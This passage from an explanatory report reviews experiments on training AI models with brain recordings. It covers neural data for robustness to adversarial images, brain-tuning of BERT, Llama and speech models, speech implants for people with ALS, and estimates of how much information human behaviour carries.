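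Researchers have mostly tried this with animals, because electrodes and microscopes can record individual neurons in them. In 2019 a team led by Zhe Li trained a network to classify pictures while also learning to represent two pictures as similar when mouse neurons responded to them similarly, much as Gwern had suggested for people. The team used responses from about 8,000 neurons in the mice's primary visual cortex (V1). In 2023 Dapello and colleagues matched a network to just 188 neurons in macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which handles a late stage of visual processing.

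*NeuroAI for AI Safety* collects these results along with two related ones. Each gain is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, on the damaged or altered pictures over the same network trained without the neural data.

| Neural data | Network | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | ResNet-18 | Random noise, 10 classes | 22.5 |
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | ResNet-34 | Random noise, 100 classes | 12.9 |
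| 188 macaque IT neurons | CORnet-S | Attacks on a familiar kind of picture | 13.3 to 20.9 |
| 188 macaque IT neurons | CORnet-S | Attacks on an unfamiliar kind of picture | 9.6 to 11.1 |
| 458 macaque V1 neurons | VGG-19 | Distorted pictures | 9.0 |
| First layers modelled on macaque V1 | Three networks | Strong attacks | 18.1 to 37.1 |

These are big effects from very few neurons. The largest gains came from networks whose first layers engineers had built to behave like V1, though the tests differ too much for a strict comparison. This method is closer to reverse-engineering than to training on recordings, since it relies on what neuroscientists already know about how V1 works.

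Most of these experiments make a weak comparison, testing a network trained with neural data against an ordinary network that nobody had tried to make robust. The most successful defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. This requires computing power but no animals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* found no theory of why the neural data helps, and no evidence that it could compete with the best defences.

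The survey's authors then ran a simulation to find out more. It is nearly the test that the 2023 forum post had called for, with one artificial network teaching another. They first made the teacher robust by adversarial training. One student learned only the teacher's answers, and another also learned to match its internal activity on normal, unaltered pictures. The results for the smallest training set, on a simple artificial task, were as follows:

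| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 45% |
| Answers and the teacher's internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training, no internal activity | 68% |

Training a student model to match a good teacher's internal activity clearly works, even without data on how the teacher responds to attacks. But adversarial training worked better, and combining the two added at most one point. The survey notes that developers might get the same one point by roughly doubling the computing power they use for adversarial training, which would be cheaper than a recording programme.

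A repeat of the simulation used small colour photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity. As the noise increased, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. This is discouraging for real recordings, particularly EEG. One way round the noise is to train a model to predict the neurons' responses and use its cleaner predictions as the target. That needs a lot of data from the same neurons, which is much easier to get from a mouse than from a person.

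### The largest test so far

Each experiment above used one or two sets of recordings. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared more than 600 image networks on eight datasets, recorded with electrodes in macaques and with fMRI, EEG and MEG in people.

Their main measure is brain alignment. A program fits a linear formula that predicts the brain's response to each picture from a network's internal activity for the same picture. It then predicts the responses to new pictures and calculates how closely these predictions correlate with the real recordings. Noise limits how well anyone could predict a recording, so the team scales the score so that a network reaching this limit would score 1.

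Networks that recognised objects more accurately also had higher alignment, although they had learned from pictures without any brain data. Training on more pictures raised alignment further, but the gains levelled off for every recording method. The correlation between accuracy and alignment might mean that making a network more like a brain would improve it, which would support brain imitation learning. It could just as well mean that good object recognition produces brain-like activity as a by-product, in which case forcing the resemblance would not improve recognition.

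Gokce and colleagues have data that bears on this, because they also fine-tuned networks on brain recordings, which means that they gave already trained networks some further training. Batches of pictures with recordings alternated with batches of labelled ImageNet pictures, so that the networks would not forget their original task. Training reduced this total:

L<sub>total</sub> = λ<sub>img</sub> L<sub>img</sub> + λ<sub>neural</sub> L<sub>neural</sub>

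L<sub>img</sub> is the loss for naming ImageNet pictures, and L<sub>neural</sub> is the error in predicting the brain recordings. The two λ values set how much each term counts, and the team used 0.1 and 1.

For ViT-S, a small version of a widely used type of image network, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Alignment also rose and accuracy fell in four other networks. ViT-S lost accuracy with recordings from each of six datasets.

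The gain in alignment is tiny but seems to be real. When the team shuffled the recordings so that each picture had the wrong brain response, alignment went down. Training on one dataset usually raised alignment on the others, including those from a different kind of device. Fine-tuning on one fMRI dataset even improved predictions of EEG more than predictions of another fMRI dataset. The network must have picked up something that different people's brains have in common, as Gwern hoped, but this did not make it better at recognising objects.

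These results also help clarify the EEG dispute. One of the EEG datasets used different objects for training and testing, so a network could not succeed by remembering when a class had appeared. Networks predicted these recordings moderately well, with a score of about 0.45, so EEG does contain information about pictures, at least after averaging over repeated viewings. The dataset includes four viewings of each training picture and 80 of each test picture. Predicting such averages is very different from identifying which of 40 classes a person saw from a single viewing.

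The fall in accuracy is evidence against the simplest version of the training-data route, in which a developer adds brain data to a good network and gets a better one. It doesn't suggest that brain data is useless, because the original training had optimised ImageNet accuracy, and almost any second goal would compete with it. The people who propose brain data mostly expect it to help with other things, such as learning from a few examples or coping with unfamiliar pictures. Gokce and colleagues, who aimed to build better models of the visual cortex rather than better AI, did not measure those. Some of the fall may also come from the extra training itself, which lasted for 20 passes through the recordings, so that a larger dataset meant more changes to the network.

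A supporter could also point out that alignment was still rising when the recordings ran out. The datasets are small by AI standards. ImageNet has more than a million labelled pictures, while the largest of these datasets covers 70,000, split among eight people. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, a similar project, used 1,200 pictures and three volunteers. Perhaps the benefits appear only with far more data.

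That is possible, but the curve is not steep. A hundredfold increase, from 1% of the recordings to all of them, raised ViT-S's alignment by 0.010 on one set of macaque recordings and by about 0.007 on three of the human datasets. At that rate, another hundredfold increase would require recordings for somewhere between one and seven million pictures and add about another 0.01. The rate could improve, since Gokce and colleagues saw the strongest gains at the larger sample sizes. But accuracy fell as alignment rose, so there is no reason to expect a more capable network even if the curve continues. The curve doesn't support the training-data route because it doesn't show any useful ability improving with the amount of brain data.

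The study's largest improvements came from using more recordings to fit the formula that translates between network and brain. The extra recordings improve the predictions without changing the network, which is useful to neuroscientists but does not improve AI.

### Teaching memory and driving

Gallo Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, report more favourable results, on tasks that involve more than naming a picture. Their loss has the same general form as the one above:

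L<sub>total</sub> = (1 − α) L<sub>task</sub> + α L<sub>transfer</sub>

L<sub>task</sub> measures how badly the network does the task, L<sub>transfer</sub> measures how much its internal activity differs from the human recordings, and α sets the balance between them. The team tried ten values of α from 0.02 to 0.2 and compared them with an α of 0, which leaves the recordings out of training.

The first task was a memory game. Six epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains watched a series of pictures and pressed a button to accept the current target or reject anything else. The target alternated between two pictures, switching after each correct acceptance. The electrodes recorded 371 neurons, mostly in the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. A program compressed the neurons' activity at each moment to seven numbers. The team then trained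 a small network to play the game while matching its own seven-number summary to the brain's. The matching loss rewarded the network for being closer to the brain's activity at the same moment of the game than to the brain's activity at other moments.

The network made the right choice in 98.7% of test steps with the best value of α, 0.02, compared with 96.7% without brain data, which is about 60% fewer errors. It also approached its final accuracy sooner with every value of α.

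For the second task, nine people drove a virtual car through a foggy city while wearing 64-channel EEG caps. The network was trained only to compress street scenes from a driving simulator to 64 numbers and rebuild them, a common first stage in training a driving system. The team also pushed the 64 numbers for each frame of the volunteers' video towards the 64 EEG readings from that moment. The average error in rebuilding new scenes fell from 0.080 to 0.071 at best, and seven of the ten values of α gave a significant improvement. The analysis excludes five of the 110 training runs, which failed completely.

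In both tasks the team also trained networks on random noise instead of brain data, and these did worse, so not just any extra target would have given the same benefit. The comparison doesn't show that the networks learned anything about memory or driving, though, because brain recordings differ from random noise in many ways. For example, they change smoothly over time, as does video from a moving car. In the memory game, the compression program used the time within each step as a guide, so the seven numbers may mostly have encoded how far through the step the network was. Gallo Aquino and colleagues accept that such structure could explain part of the benefit, and recommend controls with shuffled recordings or artificial signals that have the same statistics. After the EEG dispute, such controls seem essential. An easy first test would be to pair each moment of the drive with EEG from a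 few minutes later.

The memory result has another weakness. The network trained on only 6,800 steps of the game because that is how many the patients had played. But the rules are simple enough for a computer to generate new games, which is how the team produced the 26,000 steps for the test. A developer who wanted a better player could easily have generated more training games, and the driving simulator could also have supplied more than the 12,000 street scenes in the training set. Neither comparison included a network trained on this kind of extra data. Brain data would be more valuable for skills that nobody can simulate and that people can demonstrate only a few times, but recordings are also hardest to collect for those skills.

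## Tuning speech and language models on brain recordings

Leading AI models get most of their general ability from text, so using brain data to improve a strong language model would matter more for AGI than using it to improve an image network. Several groups have tried brain-tuning, which means training an existing model further to predict brain recordings. Their results look better than those for image networks, whose accuracy fell as brain alignment rose. But the clearest gains are in small speech models, and a text model can provide much the same improvement.

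### How brain-tuning works

The details vary between experiments, but a typical one with fMRI and a speech model goes like this:

1. A volunteer listens to stories in a scanner, which takes an image of the brain about every two seconds. Each image consists of tens of thousands of readings from small cubes of brain called voxels.
2. Because fMRI is slow, a program pairs each image with a clip of about the last ten seconds of audio.
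3. The model processes the clip, and an added output layer turns the model's internal activity into a prediction for every voxel.
4. The program measures the error, and backpropagation adjusts both the added layer and the model's own weights.
5. The researchers discard the added layer and test the model on ordinary language tasks, without any brain data.

The error is usually the average squared difference between prediction and recording:

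L = (1/n) Σ (R<sub>b</sub> − R̂<sub>b</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

R<sub>b</sub> is the recorded activity for clip b, R̂<sub>b</sub> is the predicted activity, and n is the number of clips.

### Small gains in text models

*Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) describes an early experiment in tuning BERT, a text model trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia, on brain recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Nine were recorded with fMRI and eight with MEG. The 5,176 words appeared one at a time for half a second each, so the reading took about 43 minutes.

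The tuned BERT predicted brain activity better than standard BERT did for parts of the chapter it had not trained on. A version tuned on one reader was also better at predicting the other readers' activity, so it had learned something that their brains shared. On GLUE, a collection of English language tests, most scores rose slightly. Schwartz and colleagues, who mainly wanted to study the brain, concluded only that the tuning had done no harm and may or may not have helped. They took standard BERT's scores from a public website and did not run the tests on a BERT tuned with shuffled recordings.

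Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025), in *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, tried the same idea with six native Mandarin speakers fluent in English. Each person read the same 11 stories in both languages, and the team used seven for tuning, probably about an hour and a half of reading per language. After tuning on the English recordings, English BERT improved on nine of ten English scores, and its average across all ten rose by about 0.6 points.

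Their figures also cast doubt on the biggest gains from 2019, which were on QNLI and RTE. QNLI involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Experiment | Model | QNLI (%) | RTE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Standard BERT | 89.0 | 61.0 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Best brain-tuned BERT | 91.7 | 65.4 |
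| Negi and colleagues | Standard BERT | 91.5 | 67.2 |
| Negi and colleagues | Brain-tuned BERT | 91.7 | 66.4 |

Standard BERT scored higher on RTE in the 2025 experiment than brain-tuned BERT did in 2019, and nearly as high on QNLI. The two teams may have used different versions of BERT or different settings when training it for the tests. Either way, choices unrelated to the brain can change these scores about as much as brain-tuning appeared to.

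Negi and colleagues were most interested in whether the benefit carries over to another language. They report that English BERT improved on four of seven Chinese tests after tuning on English recordings, but that count includes two ties. It lost on the other three, and its average score fell by about 0.3 points. Chinese BERT tuned on Chinese recordings improved on six of ten English scores, but a large loss on RTE left its average almost unchanged.

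*Brain-informed Fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, describes a larger version of the project that added models trained on many languages. After tuning, a multilingual model improved on eight of nine English tests and all seven Chinese tests. Tuning on recordings from bilingual readers also gave better results than tuning on recordings from monolingual readers in six of seven comparisons. This is a useful control because both sets of recordings are real brain data, although they could differ in quality. These counts don't show how large the improvements were, and in the earlier experiment most were a fraction of a point.

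### Removing brain alignment from a model

The largest text model in these experiments is Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters (adjustable weights) but is very small by current standards. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) used it along with BERT and a small version of GPT-2. The recordings came from eight people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter and six people reading 11 stories.

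Their main experiment reversed the usual procedure. They trained models to become worse at predicting brain activity and then checked whether the models' language skills suffered. The training used this total:

L = ω<sub>lm</sub> L<sub>lm</sub> + ω<sub>ba</sub> L<sub>ba</sub>

L<sub>lm</sub> is the error in predicting the words of the story, L<sub>ba</sub> is the error in predicting the brain images, and their weights were 0.1 and 10. The added output layer was trained to predict the brain images, but gradient reversal flipped the sign of the corrections before they reached the rest of the model, so training gradually removed the information that the output layer used for its predictions. A control model was trained the same way with the brain images in shuffled order.

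Merlin and Toneva tested the models on more than 200 datasets that cover grammar, meaning and reasoning. Although both kinds of model predicted the words of the stories about equally well, the models that had lost their brain alignment did worse overall on these datasets than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other.

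Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is important for language ability. However, activity in the brain's language regions depends on the words and grammar a person is reading, so removing whatever predicts this activity would probably remove information about words and grammar too, and the model would get worse for that reason. The result is good evidence that brains and language models represent some of the same things. But to support the training-data route, the recordings would have to contain something useful that the model lacks.

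The researchers also brain-tuned models in the normal direction, which is a more direct test. These models beat the shuffled controls in every setting, but the controls had also gone through gradient reversal, which could have damaged them. The brain-tuned models did better than the original models in most settings and worse in some. This is a mildly positive result, and probably the best available for text models.

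### The attempt with moral judgements

A volunteer project, *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), tried to improve models' moral judgement with public fMRI recordings from MIT. People in the scanner had read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each one from 1 to 4.

The volunteers tuned four models from the BERT family on these recordings and on ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with agreed answers. They compared the results with tuning on ETHICS alone and found no consistent improvement across 450 training runs. BERT-large gained 2.5 points on the standard questions and 1 point on the harder ones, but both gains were within the margin of error.

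The tuned models also became no better at predicting brain activity, so they seem to have learned little or nothing from the recordings. We therefore cannot conclude from this experiment whether the recordings held useful information about morality.

Much of the trouble was practical. The raw scans could have more than 200,000 voxels, contained stray signals from eyes and noses, and showed heads of different sizes. The volunteers gave up on them and used a version that another laboratory had reduced to 1,024 values per image. They also had to guess which image best represented a judgement. Of those they tried, an image from near the end of the scenario gave the best accuracy in three of the four models.

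They had hoped to show that the scans add something to the ratings people gave in the scanner, but they never ran that comparison.

### Larger gains in speech models

The strongest results come from models trained on audio. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) tuned three of these, each with about 90 million parameters: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, the half that processes audio. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had learned from about 960 hours of audio by filling in missing stretches of sound. Models like these capture much more about sound than about meaning, and typically represent "divine" as closer to "divide" than to "god".

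Eight people had each listened to 27 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, totaling 6.4 hours. The team tuned a separate copy of each model for each person, using 24 of the stories. Alignment with the brain's higher language regions rose by about 30% in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly in Whisper.

The team then gave the models six tests, such as recognising speech, identifying a spoken word and choosing the action that a command calls for. The brain-tuned models beat the originals on every test except recognising emotions, where the results were mixed. The controls are unusually thorough:

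| What the model learned to predict | Result on the language tests |
|---|---|
| The listener's brain activity | Better than the original on all tests except emotion |
| Brain activity from the wrong parts of the stories | Generally worse than the original |
| Missing stretches of the story audio, as in its original training | About the same as the original |
| The internal activity of a speech model with 800 million parameters | Equal to or better than the original, but mostly below brain-tuning |
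| The internal activity of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters | Slightly better than brain-tuning on two tests |

The team ran the story audio and Llama 2 comparisons only on wav2vec 2.0. Since shuffled recordings made the models worse and extra audio made little difference, the benefit must have come from the match between the brain activity and the story. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something useful from fMRI.

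It is less clear how much the model learned about meaning. The largest gains came on two tests: identifying the speech sounds in a clip, and sorting sentences into three groups that the dataset's creators had based on the sounds in the sentences. Neither test obviously requires understanding what was said. Moussa and colleagues treat them as tests of meaning partly because training on Llama 2's activity also improved results on them.

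Most of the tests also used a simple classifier on each of the model's layers and averaged the results, which measures how easily a classifier can extract the information from a typical layer. A developer would instead pick the best layer or train the whole model for the task, and brain-tuning's advantage might then be smaller. The exception was speech recognition, where the team trained the whole model and brain-tuning still helped.

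In a follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained a single model on brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. Brain alignment rose by up to 50%, and the tuned model needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original model did. This is an advance for neuroscience. On the two tests involving speech sounds, performance improved with more recordings until it matched that of a model trained on Llama 2's activity.

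### A dense signal, or something text already supplies

These results may mean that brain recordings are a very dense training signal. The 6.4 hours of stories were less than 0.7% of the audio wav2vec 2.0 had already processed, yet they improved its performance on several tasks. After the team removed the noisiest voxels, each brain image still contained 30,000 to 50,000 readings, whereas a label for the same clip might be a single word.

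*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) also provides evidence that the models learn about the brain and not just about the scanner. Models tuned on fMRI became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. As the number of stories increased, the tuned models' fMRI predictions also improved faster than the original model's.

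The other interpretation is that the speech models lacked knowledge of language that is easier to get from text. The comparison with Llama 2, which learned from text and not brain scans, supports this. Its internal activity is also a dense signal, and tuning the speech models on that activity, using the same kind of stories, worked at least as well as brain-tuning on the tests where brain-tuning helped most. This interpretation would also explain why brain-tuning does so little for BERT, which has already learned from text.

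Whisper is an apparent exception, because it trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text and its encoder still improved a lot. But the encoder had plenty of room to improve. The team tested it without the decoder, the half that writes the words, and before tuning it scored close to chance on many of the tests.

Collecting brain recordings costs far more than using Llama 2's activity. At Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of $1,000 an hour for fMRI, the three listeners' recordings would cost about $48,000. Training on Llama 2's activity took about ten hours on two graphics processors, compared with six for brain-tuning, and the extra time would cost a few dollars. Llama 2 was expensive to create, but both it and the fMRI recordings are publicly available. A developer who wanted more recordings would have to pay for the scanning.

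The second reading therefore fits the current evidence better, but it isn't certain, because a model can improve equally from two signals while learning different things from each. An easy next experiment would be to train one speech model on both brain recordings and Llama 2's activity. If it beat the models trained on either one alone, the recordings would be adding something that Llama 2's activity doesn't.

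### Language models become more brain-like from text alone

There is good evidence that language models become more brain-like simply by learning from text, so brain-tuning may have less to add as models improve. *Brain–LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared seven language models with fMRI recordings from 112 people following *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Alignment depended on which language dominated a model's training text. A model trained mainly on Chinese reversed the pattern found in a model with the same architecture trained mainly on English.

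Further training on text, without any brain recordings, can also raise brain alignment. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023), GPT-2 XL became better at predicting MEG recordings after training on datasets about social situations and the physical world. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes similar improvements from training models to follow instructions.

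One explanation is that brains and language models both build abstract summaries of what they hear or read. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that the layers that best predict brain activity often come well before the last one, where the model produces its next word. In a 40-layer text model with 13 billion parameters, layer 29 best predicted fMRI recordings and layer 24 best predicted electrode recordings. Both are near layer 25, where the model's activity varies in the largest number of independent ways.

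The evidence on whether alignment keeps growing with model size is mixed. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, found that larger text models predicted brain responses better from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, but this 240-fold increase improved the predictions by only about 15%. Moussa and colleagues cite the same work as showing that speech models plateau at around 700 million parameters. In image networks, the gains from more pictures also levelled off.

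Moussa and colleagues hope brain-tuning can get speech models past their plateau. That would be valuable to neuroscientists, but it might not matter for AI. The brain activity that models fail to predict could partly reflect abilities they lack, but it could also reflect the listener's memories, mood or bodily state. Learning to predict the effects of a listener's boredom, for example, would raise a model's brain alignment without making it more capable.

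How the benefit of brain-tuning changes with model size is more relevant to AGI, and the limited evidence on this is discouraging. When Moussa and colleagues tuned larger speech models on the same recordings, performance on language tasks improved less. A brain-tuned HuBERT with 90 million parameters performed nearly as well as an ordinary HuBERT with 320 million, but a developer can usually use the larger model instead.

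### A comparison that would separate the two readings

A fair test would train four copies of a large, recent text model on different data, using the same amount of computation for each. The first would train on brain recordings, the second on the same recordings in shuffled order, the third on text or expert answers that cost as much as the recordings, and the fourth on the internal activity of a stronger model. The third copy would be a strong baseline, because the $48,000 needed for 48 hours of scanning would pay for 2,400 hours of human work at $20 an hour.

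The shuffled copy is necessary because a capable model can do well without using the brain data. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B was given fMRI recordings and was supposed to identify the words people had heard, but it made little use of the noisy recordings and generated likely text instead.

The tests should cover tasks that the original model still does badly, since it has probably learned most of what GLUE measures. If the copy trained on real recordings scored highest, and did so again with larger models, that would be strong evidence that the recordings carry a dense and distinctive signal. If the copy trained on extra text or expert answers scored as well, developers would have little reason to pay for the scans. No brain-tuning experiment so far has combined a large model with equal spending and computation.

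## Speech implants and how much information they read out

Most of the experiments so far used fMRI or EEG, which blur together the activity of thousands or millions of neurons. The gains might therefore have been small because the recordings were poor, rather than because the idea is bad. Implants that turn attempted speech into text are a good way to check, because they detect the spikes of individual neurons and are the most successful BCIs to date.

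### From electrode to sentence

To speak, the brain sends commands to the muscles of the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The disease ALS can leave those muscles unable to respond properly, but neurons in the speech motor cortex still fire when the person tries to talk. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a complete system that uses these spikes. Their participant, a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023, has four Utah arrays with 64 electrodes each. The system works in five steps:

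1. Each of the 256 electrodes picks up a voltage, which the equipment measures 30,000 times a second.
2. A program counts a spike whenever the voltage dips below a threshold. It also measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur. With two features per electrode, this gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the latest numbers into a probability for each of the 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of American English.
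4. A language model with a vocabulary of 125,000 words looks for word sequences that fit both the phonemes and ordinary English.
5. When the man finishes a sentence, a large language model scores the best candidates again, and the winner appears on the screen. A synthetic voice that resembles his own can then read it aloud.

Researchers train the network on recordings of the participant trying to say sentences shown on a screen, so they know the intended sentence for each recording.

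How much information a speech implant reads out depends greatly on where its electrodes are. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) placed two arrays in the ventral premotor cortex and two in Broca's area, a region that neurologists have associated with speech since the nineteenth century. One second of activity from the premotor arrays was enough to distinguish 50 words with 94% accuracy. The arrays in Broca's area provided almost no information about words, phonemes or mouth movements. The implants work because they record brain activity related to the movements of speech, which doesn't require access to the thought behind it.

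### Speed and accuracy

The participant in the 2023 experiment was a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. She produced text more than three times as fast as the previous record for a BCI, although Willett and colleagues considered the error rate with the large vocabulary too high for everyday use.

*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results from the man with 256 electrodes, twice as many as the woman had in the speech motor cortex. After 30 minutes of training data, the system decoded sentences from a 50-word vocabulary with 99.6% accuracy. The next day, with another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and accuracy later settled at 97.5%. The man had been communicating at six or seven words per minute with a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter.

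The 2026 results come from the same man, after the team improved the software and let him use the system at home without researchers.

| Experiment | Electrodes used | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 128 | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 128 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 256 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
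| Card and colleagues, 2026, speaking aloud | 256 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthing silently | 256 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The best accuracy in 2026 was 99.2%, and the man's average speed at home was 56 words per minute, but he did not achieve both at once. He was most accurate when he tried to speak aloud, which tired him and slowed him down.

All the figures in the table come from prompted sentences. In his own conversations, the system got 53.3% of sentences completely right, and he corrected another 12.9%. The drop is smaller than it seems because his sentences averaged about 11 words, and at 96.5% accuracy only about two-thirds of 11-word sentences would be perfect if errors occurred at random. He also judged strictly, marking a sentence down for a missing plural. In nearly two years he produced 1.96 million words this way and kept a full-time job.

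The implant is a huge improvement for the man, but it would be slower than typing for a healthy researcher, since a fast typist manages 120 words per minute. Even he could select large buttons on a screen more quickly with a cheap eye tracker, though the implant was much better with small ones.

### Inner speech

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether such implants can also detect words that people only imagine saying, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They recorded brain activity from four participants, including the woman and the man above, and decoded imagined sentences in real time from three of them. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14 to 33% of words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, it got 26 to 54% wrong. Imagined words produced a similar pattern of activity to attempted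 words, but a weaker one.

One of their experiments bears on Donoso's claim that brain recordings contain information that behaviour leaves out. The woman saw a sequence of three arrows, remembered it briefly, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited, a decoder could partly identify the arrows from activity in her speech motor cortex. The researchers then asked her to memorise some sequences as words and others as pictures. She recalled every sequence correctly either way, but the signal was stronger when she used words, so the electrodes had picked up a difference in how she did the task that her performance did not show.

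This is a real but rather small example of hidden information. The effect was weaker in a second participant, and either participant could have told the researchers which method they were using. When participants thought freely, for instance about a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the sentences were gibberish. To record people's reasoning, a developer would need to decode something much closer to free thought than a list of arrows.

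### How much the language model contributes

In the 2023 experiment, 19.7% of the phonemes the network produced were wrong with the large vocabulary. If these errors were random, a four-phoneme word would be entirely right only about 42% of the time, but 76% of the words in the final text were right. The language model raised the accuracy by choosing real words that fit the sentence.

The language model's contribution is even clearer in the small-vocabulary results. The phoneme error rate was slightly higher, at 21.4%, but the word error rate fell to 9.1% because the language model had only 50 words to choose from. Willett and colleagues also ran the large-vocabulary recordings through a better language model, and the word error rate fell from 23.8% to 17.4% with no change in the brain data.

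However, the language model built the sentences from the phonemes it was given, four out of five of which were right. It had no other information about what the woman wanted to say.

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang and colleagues (2023) used fMRI to scan three people for 16 hours each while they listened to stories. Their decoder used a language model to propose next words, predicted the brain activity each candidate would cause, and kept the candidates whose predicted activity best matched the scan. It often recovered the gist but usually got the exact words wrong. When a speaker said they didn't have a driving licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive.

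The fMRI decoder is far less precise than an implant, but it draws on activity across much of the cortex and recovers meaning instead of mouth movements. Meaning may be the more interesting target for training AI. But the language model fills in so much of the detail that a developer who trained a new model on the decoded text would largely be training it on the old model's predictions.

### Is the hardware or the software holding BCIs back?

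Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, thinks better AI cannot make up for weak recordings. His *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* distinguishes between model-limited systems, which receive enough information but use it badly, and information-limited systems, which never receive it. Better software would help a model-limited system, but in an information-limited one it can only guess. If a traffic sign in a dark photograph is unreadable, a program may correctly guess "stop" from the sign's shape, but it cannot guess a message about today's delays.

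Angle thinks today's BCIs are limited by how much information they read out, especially those with electrodes on the brain's surface or inside a blood vessel. According to Angle, devices in blood vessels transmit less than one bit per second, enough for three or four words per minute. At that rate, an AI would have to predict nearly every word of a normal conversation, and the user would choose from its suggestions.

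Paradromics has an interest in this argument because it makes implants that record from many individual neurons. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first participant in the company's speech trial, a 68-year-old woman whose implant has more than 400 electrodes.

The principle is sound, and some evidence supports it. When Willett and colleagues repeated their analysis with different numbers of electrodes, each doubling of the electrode count cut word errors by about 43%. The man with twice as many electrodes also had far fewer errors, but he differed from the woman in other ways and his system used better language models.

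But by Angle's own test, a system is model-limited if another system can do better with the same input. That makes the 2023 implant partly model-limited, since a better language model reduced its errors by about a quarter. The man's accuracy rose from 97.5% to 99.2% with the same electrodes after the team collected more training data and replaced the network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

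One speech system that used surface electrodes was faster than any in the table above. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review, lists its speed as 78 words per minute with 25% of words wrong, though its vocabulary was only about 1,000 words.

Angle's argument mostly weakens the case for the training-data route. If software cannot restore what a device never recorded, a bigger AI model cannot recover the detail missing from a dataset of blurred recordings, and can only fill the gaps using what it has already learned.

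### The data budget

If better recordings are the answer, a developer could start estimating how many it needs from the amount of information in human behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements of typing, memory contests, video games and laboratory tasks, and concludes that people generally act on about 10 bits per second.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist presses about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards at world-record speed means taking in about 18 bits per second. Estimates for some other activities are higher, such as 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, so 10 is a rough typical value and not a strict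 limit. By the same method, the man with the implant communicates at just under 5 bits per second.

Suppose that a developer wanted to record as much information from one person's behaviour as there is in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. Suppose also that each token carries 10 bits:

15 × 10<sup>12</sup> tokens × 10 bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> seconds, or about 475,000 years

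Changing the assumptions changes the estimate, but not enough to make the plan feasible for one person. At one bit per character, a typical token would carry four or five bits, which would cut the time by more than half. Using the figure for speech would reduce the original estimate to about 120,000 years.

Recording more people would help much more. A million people could supply the same amount in under nine months if devices recorded them during all their waking hours. But only a handful of people have speech implants. The man's 1.96 million words come to 2.6 million tokens, at about three words for every four tokens. To collect about as much text as it already has, the developer would need nearly six million people who used their implants as much as he did.

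### The reply, and why raw bits are not useful bits

Supporters of brain data can reply that the calculation measures behaviour, while they want the processes that lead to it. An implant records far more than a person's words. If the equipment stores each voltage measurement as 16 bits, the man's 256 electrodes produce about 123 million bits per second, or 12 million times as much as his behaviour does.

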